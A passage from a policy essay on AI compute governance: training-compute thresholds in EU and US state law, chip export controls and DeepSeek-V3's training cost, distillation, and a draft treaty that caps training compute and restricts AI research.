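A regulator can keep the number of covered models small by raising the threshold. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review the figure periodically. Compute at the frontier has been doubling about every six months, so a tenfold increase would offset about 20 months of growth. It would also allow models with any given dangerous ability to be trained below the threshold sooner, by one year if the compute needed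 falls tenfold a year.

To keep covering an ability as the compute it requires falls, the regulator would have to lower the threshold instead. If that compute falls tenfold a year, the EU's threshold would have to drop to 10²² FLOP after three years. Renting chips for a training run of that size costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so the rule would apply to university laboratories and perhaps to hobbyists. Regulators therefore can't fix both failures with a single threshold, however often they revise it.

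Someone also needs the authority and knowledge to revise the definition. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that legislators name a capable body to update it, state the law's purpose to guide that body, and make sure the body gets the information it needs. The EU has given the Commission this power, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

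Legislators could avoid repeated revisions by defining the threshold as a share of the largest known training run, perhaps a tenth. The number of covered models would then stay fairly small. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, though it presumes a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold.

This fixes only the first failure and makes the second worse. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year while the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold, the ratio of that needed compute to the threshold falls by a factor of 40 a year. An ability that starts out needing ten times the threshold would drop below it in about seven and a half months, compared with a year under a fixed threshold. Companies would also find it hard to plan, because a rival's secret training run could change their legal position.

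### Adjusting for efficiency

The most direct way to account for better methods is to count effective compute instead of training compute. The threshold would then stay closer to a fixed level of ability, and a model with that ability could no longer fall below the threshold just because it took less compute to train.

The compute-equivalent gain is hard to estimate. Anson Ho's range for the yearly improvement in efficiency includes both twofold and 50-fold. After two years, a run of a given size would count four times as much at the lower rate and 2,500 times as much at the higher one. Measuring each model separately would be better, but the result would come only after training, and a company could dispute almost any choice of test. The adjustment would also bring in as many small developers as lowering the threshold does, since both aim to follow the same ability as it requires less compute.

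### Testing what models can do

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk. This could in principle fix both failures, because the law would cover a small model if tests showed it had a dangerous ability, and ordinary models that passed the tests would avoid the extra duties.

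However, tests come late and cover only known dangers. A regulator also needs to decide which of the many new models to test, and training compute is one of the few things it can use before seeing them. LawAI therefore recommends using compute as the initial filter and evaluations as its complement. The EU's law comes closest to this arrangement, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute than the threshold. The Illinois definition depends on compute alone. Under the text the state Senate passed, a developer whose model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is encouraged but not required to report critical incidents.

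### Regulating companies instead of models

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as governments already regulate insurers and financial firms. According to the proposal, criteria based on a model's characteristics can quickly become outdated, and giving a regulator the power to update them may not solve the problem.

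Company-wide duties would cover a dangerous ability even if it appeared in one of the company's smaller, cheaper models, or through heavy use of inference. They would also spare small businesses that cross a compute threshold as chips get cheaper. The state laws adopt only part of this idea. A company must first train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a $500 million revenue test then decides which of these frontier developers have the heaviest duties. A revenue test can also miss a new company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything.

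A spending test would catch that company. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it will buy more each year as hardware improves. On its own, the spending test would therefore exempt ordinary models as computation gets cheaper, but it would also exempt a small developer that reproduced a dangerous ability for a few million dollars, as would a test based on revenue. The European Commission could still designate that developer's model after someone had tested it, but this would be too late to control the copies if the developer had already put the model online for anyone to download.

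## Whether chip export controls survive cheaper training

A compute threshold is useful only while its number of FLOP corresponds to some level of ability, and better methods keep changing that level. Chip export controls, by contrast, are meant to give American AI companies more computing power than China's, and the United States can keep that advantage even if both countries learn to train the same model with a tenth of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling chips to China, intended to ensure that Chinese computing capability does not exceed American capability or supply.

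Cheaper training therefore doesn't defeat export controls the way it defeats a compute threshold. It can still reduce the value of an advantage in chips, depending on whether we measure that advantage in ability or in time.

### The controls in December 2026

The US government has changed its chip export rules repeatedly since October 2022. Nvidia responded to the first version with the H800, which had slower connections to other chips, and the government banned that too in October 2023. President Trump loosened the rules in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

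The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, put this into effect in January 2026. It now reviews applications to export chips up to roughly the H200's level case by case, and still presumes it will refuse anything more powerful. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. They may ship China at most half as many units of a product as they have shipped to customers in the United States. This cap is a ratio, so better training methods don't make it obsolete.

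In July a commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the company gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. So by late 2026 the Chinese government was holding up chips that the American government was willing to sell.

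The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.

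"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. For 16-bit arithmetic, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At its full rated speed, a cluster of that size could perform 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 days. It is already big enough to train DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that started the argument over whether export controls work. Unlike the ratio in the January rule, this limit is an absolute number, so it will restrict less as training needs less compute, just as a compute threshold does. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the same rented cluster will be able to train a model in 2027 that would take ten such clusters today.

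### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report describes V3 as comparable in performance to leading American models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

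In January 2025 DeepSeek followed it with R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% because investors doubted that AI companies would need so many chips.

The $5.576 million covers only the final training of V3 and, as DeepSeek's report states, excludes earlier research and experiments. It includes just $10,000 for post-training, during which V3 learned reasoning from the outputs of a DeepSeek R1-series model, and it excludes the cost of training that model.

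DeepSeek also seems to have owned far more chips than it used for this run. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which Amodei values at roughly $1 billion. The 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster are about 4% of that total. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, in early 2025 that about 10,000 of the 50,000 were reportedly H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of these estimates.

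Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Sanderson and colleagues argue more carefully that hardware controls may slow a country down but can't completely prevent it from building models close to the frontier. Their evidence is that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, while DeepSeek's V3 performed at least as well after about an eleventh as many hours on a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The elevenfold difference partly reflects the choice of comparison, since Llama 3.1 was an ordinary Transformer that used all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek's chief executive evidently thought the controls had some effect. Sanderson and colleagues quote him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

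V3 is also a test of an early version of the controls, the 2022 rule. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and their only important weakness was slow communication between chips. Its engineers scheduled the training so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which hid most of the delay. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed quite early that developers could get around this limit. So V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but much weaker evidence about how well a rule that keeps out the chips themselves would work.

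### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei argues that V3 roughly fits the expected decline in training costs. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so he expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less by then. He also judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. Together, these two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper than the American models without any breakthrough.

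Amodei says Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but won't give an exact figure. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3, a difference within the expected saving.

Both of Amodei's factors are open to challenge. If progress is threefold a year, nine months of it gives only a factor of 2.3, and the expected saving drops to 4.6-fold. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputes the other factor. It points out that Amodei used the original Sonnet for the dates but compared V3's quality with a later version, which was the one that beat V3 at programming. If V3 was only as good as the original Sonnet, the trend predicts a saving of three- to fourfold, and DeepSeek did somewhat better than that. Neither correction comes close to supporting the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

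*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides independent support for the training compute DeepSeek reported for V3. It applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek hid a much larger final run. But the formulas don't predict how good the model will be, so they can't settle whether V3 got unusual ability from its compute.

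Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits if a rival can't buy chips. But people who reject his policy accept much of his account of V3. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer calls V3 the inevitable next step in the race and credits it to very good engineering with existing techniques. The engineer disagrees with Amodei about whether export controls can decide who wins.

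### What companies do with the savings

The fact that DeepSeek's training cost was on trend doesn't by itself show that export controls will keep working. If training becomes four times cheaper every year, a country with few chips can soon train a model as good as today's best. Amodei answers that there will be better models by then, because companies put their savings into larger training runs. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can also use them, in runs that cost billions of dollars.

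On this basis, he forecast in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips, and argued that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from having them too.

The part about spending has held up well. ABC News cites the International Energy Agency's finding that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025. The agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. Cheaper training did not lead these companies to buy fewer chips, although many of the chips are used to serve customers and never to train a large model.

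Amodei's claims about smuggling look weaker. He wrote that a company could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that it might be physically difficult to smuggle a million chips. Congress is now investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China involving a Megaspeed executive. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a congressman as saying that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed under oath in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang maintains that Nvidia never knowingly sold to a customer who was diverting chips.

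SemiAnalysis puts the total much higher. Restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's data. At roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. If this is even approximately right, smuggling has reached a scale that Amodei thought it probably couldn't.

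He also did not foresee that Washington would approve H200 sales and Beijing would then hold them up. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are twelve times as many as DeepSeek reportedly owned in early 2025. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang argues restrictions help Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, build a protected market at home, while Amodei still says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. In 2025 Amodei expected Chinese chips to take 10 to 15 years to catch up. Beijing seems prepared to accept less computing power now to shorten that time. If it succeeds, America's relative advantage will shrink however training methods change.

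### How a lead in chips becomes a lead in ability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given ability takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys greater ability, which also helps the richest developers. In the paper's model, the richest developer reaches a new ability first and has moved on to something better by the time a smaller one can afford it.

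Amodei's curve, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, shows how this works for two countries. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's chips and solves 60% of coding tasks, while the follower solves 40%. Both then learn a method that is ten times as efficient. The leader rises to 80% and the follower to 60%, and the gap is 20 points, as before. (If new methods make the curve steeper, as the Transformer seems to have done, the same tenfold lead is worth more than 20 points.)

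The gap in time behaves differently. Let G be the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. It has a tenth of the leader's effective compute today, so it reaches the leader's present level after t years, when

Gᵗ = 10, or t = ln(10)/ln(G)

If the follower's methods improve fourfold a year and its supply of chips stays constant, G is 4 and the delay is 1.7 years. If it also triples its computing power every year, G is 12 and the delay is only 0.9 years. The same formula works for other leads:

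| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Gap on the coding test | Delay if G is 4 | Delay if G is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 points | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10-fold | 20 points | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 30-fold | 30 points | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

Export controls can therefore lengthen the delay by increasing the leader's advantage and by slowing the growth of the follower's computing power, which lowers G. They do not affect the part of G that comes from better methods, so faster progress in methods shortens the delay even when the controls work perfectly.

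The 2-fold row is the American advantage if China bought its full quota under the January rule and the H200 were the best chip either country had. American companies also have newer chips that China can't buy, so their advantage should be larger.

This loss of time weakens one of the main safety arguments for export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he worries about a close race, in which neither country would have time to be careful. If the United States were two years ahead, he suggested, it could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. A two-year lead requires a 16-fold advantage in effective compute if G is 4, but a 144-fold advantage if G is 12. With only a tenfold advantage and a G of 12, spending six months on safety would leave the leader about five months ahead.

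### Secret methods and copied models

The example assumes that both countries have equally good methods. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the longer paper, note that the leader may keep its best methods secret. The leader also tends to increase its spending faster than anyone else. A leader with ten times as many chips, and secret methods that make each chip three times as productive, has a 30-fold advantage. So far DeepSeek has published much about its methods, while the leading American companies publish little about theirs. This difference should help the Americans.

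Methods are hard to keep secret, though, and a finished model is even easier to move. If a developer puts a model's parameters online, anyone can run it without paying to train it, and no later export rule can undo the release. Theft could have the same result. The rule that took effect in November 2026 also removed an unenforced control on exporting the parameters of some advanced models, so American policy now relies even more on controlling chips.

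Distillation lets the follower benefit from the leader's computation without having its chips or parameters, since the follower can often collect the model answers it needs through an ordinary paid account. If this cuts the compute the follower needs for training by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage in chips lowers its score on the coding test by only about 10 points, and the delay at a G of 4 falls from 20 months to about 10.

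On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Nobody has established how much distillation helped the Chinese models. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

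Each government has reasons to prefer its own version. If the American official is right, much of China's recent progress depends on access to American models, and the chip controls may be working better than the narrow gap suggests. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese companies have either found good methods of their own or obtained more chips than the US government intended.

Chip controls can't do much about distillation in either case, because it takes little computation to ask a model questions. Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that companies develop statistical tests for whether one model has learned from another, since a copy tends to pick up the original's mannerisms. Some companies hide their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful training material, but customers can still read the answers and use them to train other models.

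### Chips for running models

Even if the follower matched the leader's best model, the follower would still need chips to run it. A country with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy reason for longer. More efficient methods help both countries and don't change this ratio. This may be the most durable advantage of export controls, since neither distilling nor stealing a model gives the follower more chips.

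It also means a control aimed only at training would miss a lot of computation. Nvidia's H20, which the United States still allowed the company to sell to China in early 2025, was poorly suited to training but good at running models. Amodei wanted to ban it because reasoning models use so much computation to produce answers, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad. Whether they can do this on a large scale will depend on how the government enforces the new limit on rented chips.

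### Abilities that are dangerous at a fixed level

A relative advantage matters most when models compete directly. If two trading firms use AI against each other, a small lead can bring most of the profit, and something similar may be true of armies. On other tasks, a lead eventually stops mattering. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A more accurate program would be of little extra use, so smaller developers are no longer at a practical disadvantage.

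The risk from a dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon, depends on whether someone has it at all. Suppose the danger begins at 60% on some test, and the leader scores 60% today while the follower scores 40%. If the follower's effective compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches 60% in 1.7 years. The leader has reached 80% by then, but that doesn't make the follower's ability any less dangerous.

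Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period and think governments should use it to prepare. In some fields the leader's better models can help, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. In biology, attackers may have such a large natural advantage that a better model offers little defence.

Export controls can extend this period but not make it permanent. To keep a rival below a fixed level of ability indefinitely, the United States would have to cut the rival's computing power as fast as methods improve, which Anson Ho estimates is tenfold a year. A ban on new exports can't do that, because it leaves the rival with the chips it already has.

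## Caps on training compute and the case for restricting research

Supporters of a compute cap want to keep everyone, including the countries that impose it, below a fixed level of ability. The cap fails if better methods let anyone exceed that level with the compute it allows. Better methods are less of a threat to a reporting threshold, because governments can at least get a warning when a dangerous ability first appears in a large model. Under a cap, nobody trains the larger model, so governments get no such warning. The ability may first appear in a model that the cap allows, and many other developers may be able to afford the same training run.

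Frontier developers now use most of their savings from better methods for larger runs. If a legal cap forbids larger runs, further progress in training has to come from better methods and data at the permitted amount of compute. The speed of that progress determines how long the cap remains effective.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a complete draft treaty built around a cap on training compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto.

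| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

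The cap is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the largest permitted training run would cost about $700,000. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and it was one of 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using these older models.

Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a data centre open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

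Larger hidden clusters are a serious problem. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, in about four months. The treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, but the United States and China must both agree to each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers.

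### Why the treaty restricts research

Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make the cap ineffective if research continues. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks just as fast. After about two and a half years at that rate, a single H100 could do work that takes 16 now. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the researchers doubt that governments could or should monitor them. Threefold is a cautious assumption, since Scher's estimate for catch-up progress was 16- to 60-fold.

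They also worry that the next large improvement might come with little warning. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. An approach other than neural networks might need so little compute that the cap would not affect it.

The treaty would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The ban would also cover techniques for training one model across many small, separate sites, which could let developers avoid the monitored data centres. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each country would have to punish people who did. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

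There are precedents for controlling research, but not all are encouraging. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. Scher and colleagues also cite the US export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. Sastry and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from cryptography, because the government failed to control the RSA algorithm.

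### What researchers could invent under a cap

Experiments need compute too, so a strict enough limit on chips might slow research without a ban on ideas. In 2025, Barnett tested this with the pretraining methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He identified 36, went back to the paper that introduced each one, and estimated the computation its experiments used and the speed of the hardware. These are some of his estimates:

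| Method | Purpose | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Relates all the words in a text to one another | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of a chip's memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | 50,000 |

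Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to test, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware; ZeRO's developers used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

By Barnett's count, about half of the methods would still have been possible if no project could have used more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Limiting each project to eight H100s gives about the same result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the corresponding amount of computation at about 10²¹ FLOP.

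Both of Barnett's caps are much stricter than the limits in the draft treaty, which leaves 16 H100s and any single run below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. Under the treaty's limits on chips and training, people could therefore still have developed at least half of these methods, unless its ban on research stopped them. The Transformer fits under both caps. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the progress they examined, but a simple count of methods gives it the same weight as a new way to split text.

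Barnett's figures understate how much compute the research used, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale. Those later tests matter because many ideas that work in small experiments stop working in big ones. If he had included all this, fewer methods would have fitted under the caps. But researchers with little compute would also have used it more carefully, and might have looked for methods that suit small runs. His study covers neither post-training nor the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, so the true share could be higher or lower than half.

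A cap might slow future research more. Among methods that took significant computation to develop, the amount used has risen about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues until 2028, a typical new method will take 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments on the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it, so the trend doesn't show that new ideas require that much.

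Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute a larger role, because in their model investment in compute also produces better methods. Compute and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and they conclude that slower growth in compute would mean proportionally slower growth in task length. If that is right, a limit on compute would slow methods too, and a separate research ban would matter less. But the model assumes that AI cannot keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate without more hardware, and such improvement is one of the dangers the treaty is supposed to prevent. Whitfill and colleagues also describe their experimental evidence as limited.

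### How long a cap might last

Researchers could have invented the Transformer under Barnett's caps but would have missed most of its benefit, because its advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run. Forethought uses this point to argue that a hard cap would last longer than Scher and colleagues expect. Their threefold rate comes from years in which developers kept increasing compute. Based on Gundlach's earlier figures, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months with compute growing as it did historically, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

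The decay formula for thresholds shows what this would mean for a cap:

| Compute a dangerous model needs today | Time until it fits, halving every 7 months | Halving every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the cap | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 times the cap | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 times the cap | 3.9 years | 7.2 years |

Forethought concludes that governments would have less need to ban research. That conclusion follows, but even the longer times are short compared with a pause that might have to last decades. At these rates, a cap on training compute without research restrictions would delay the problem by a few more years.

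The 13-month figure is also only a rough guide to how long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remain effective, because it describes training runs a million times smaller. The cap could last far longer than the figure suggests, since developers can't repeat the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that produced most of the measured progress. But the figure leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data, and a cap might hardly slow the data improvements that work best in small runs.

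Another difficulty is that the treaty would let people keep using older models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers might train smaller models on the older models' answers. Until the smaller models caught up, the compute needed to reach a given capability could fall at the much faster rates measured for catch-up progress. Inspectors could review training data to prevent this, but Scher warns that improvements in data may be hard to detect or even define. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data as a possible solution.

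### Slowing research while compute grows

AI 2040, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, would let training runs keep growing but try to slow improvements in methods. The nonprofit is known for a 2025 forecast of how AI development could end in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin.

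According to Forethought, the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while governments slowed progress in methods. Governments can see large data centres, so progress from building them is easier to control than progress from ideas.

Forethought expects this to be difficult if the best future methods, like the best past ones, help more at larger scale. Larger runs would make their advantages bigger and so easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer, someone who built a very poor version today might find it only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and would still see at once that it was worth using. Larger computers would also let researchers find methods that nobody could have tested before.

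How serious this is depends on how quickly the advantage grows. Suppose a new method is only twice as efficient as current ones at 10²⁶ FLOP, so researchers overlook it. In the early version of Gundlach's results that Forethought cites, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28-fold at 10¹⁷. If the new method's advantage grows that fast, the method will be roughly 200 times as efficient as current ones at 10³² FLOP, and regulators could hardly keep companies from noticing. If the advantage grows only as fast as Krajewski and colleagues estimate for mixture-of-experts models, the method will be less than five times as efficient at that scale.

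Regulators would have to decide which methods to allow while the reward for using forbidden ones kept rising. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor compute but contains no procedures for making decisions.

### Whether governments could enforce a research ban

Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of eight H100s in the world. A secret project with that much hardware could in principle develop about half of the methods in Barnett's study. Research on methods that help mainly in large runs should be easier to detect, because researchers need larger experiments to confirm that they work. But methods that work well in small runs would undermine a cap fastest, and researchers could also test these most easily in secret.

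Enforcement would therefore have to focus on people as well as chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at finding secret projects. Known AI companies could accept automated reviews of their code. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to use the results of secret research on monitored computers.

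Restricting research would be easier because few people, probably tens of thousands, can advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. Even if he is right, progress might not fall by the same proportion, since the people who continued could include a well-funded government team.

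AI systems that do research would make enforcement much harder. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it by the time any treaty takes effect. Governments can interview and monitor a limited number of human experts, but anyone with the right model and enough chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were doing, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

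Ansari finds that the tools most useful for verifying a treaty, such as circuits that count a chip's operations, are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, followed by another four years before enough data centres had them. Until then, the treaty would rely heavily on inspectors inside data centres. If the inspectors could not tell whether chips were being misused, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

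### Decisions that governments could not reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments should prepare for a cap even if they don't want one yet, because they may lose the ability to impose it. He describes 15 developments that could make restraint harder and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These include continued progress in methods and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

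Once researchers have published a better method, no government can withdraw it. A finished model is almost as hard to eliminate. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Even if a country deleted every copy, it could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. A government that failed to prevent the training would therefore have to monitor far smaller groups of chips to prevent the model's use.

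Nobody knows where the point of no return is, because researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. Governments could start by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware.

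The case is strongest for these measures, which require relatively little sacrifice and would also help governments enforce export controls and thresholds. The case for banning research immediately is weaker. If nobody can see the point of no return, governments could use this argument to justify acting at almost any time, and they could not use it to decide how much to sacrifice.

### The costs and the level of the cap

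Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the full treaty would give up useful AI, impose losses on companies and investors, and end the American lead. They describe restrictions on research as "normally a bad idea" and defend these only because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone who considers that risk remote, or expects researchers to solve the safety problems as they go, has much less reason to support the treaty.

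Governments could also abuse the powers that enforcement requires. Scher warns that they might use surveillance of researchers to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. International oversight and narrow legal powers might make abuse less likely, but the treaty would still give governments unusual control over what scientists may study.

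The right level for the cap is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and it left some room for methods to improve. If danger begins far above this level, the treaty would prohibit many useful models for little benefit. If it begins just above, the coalition would soon have to lower the cap. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the cap immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs American and Chinese approval.

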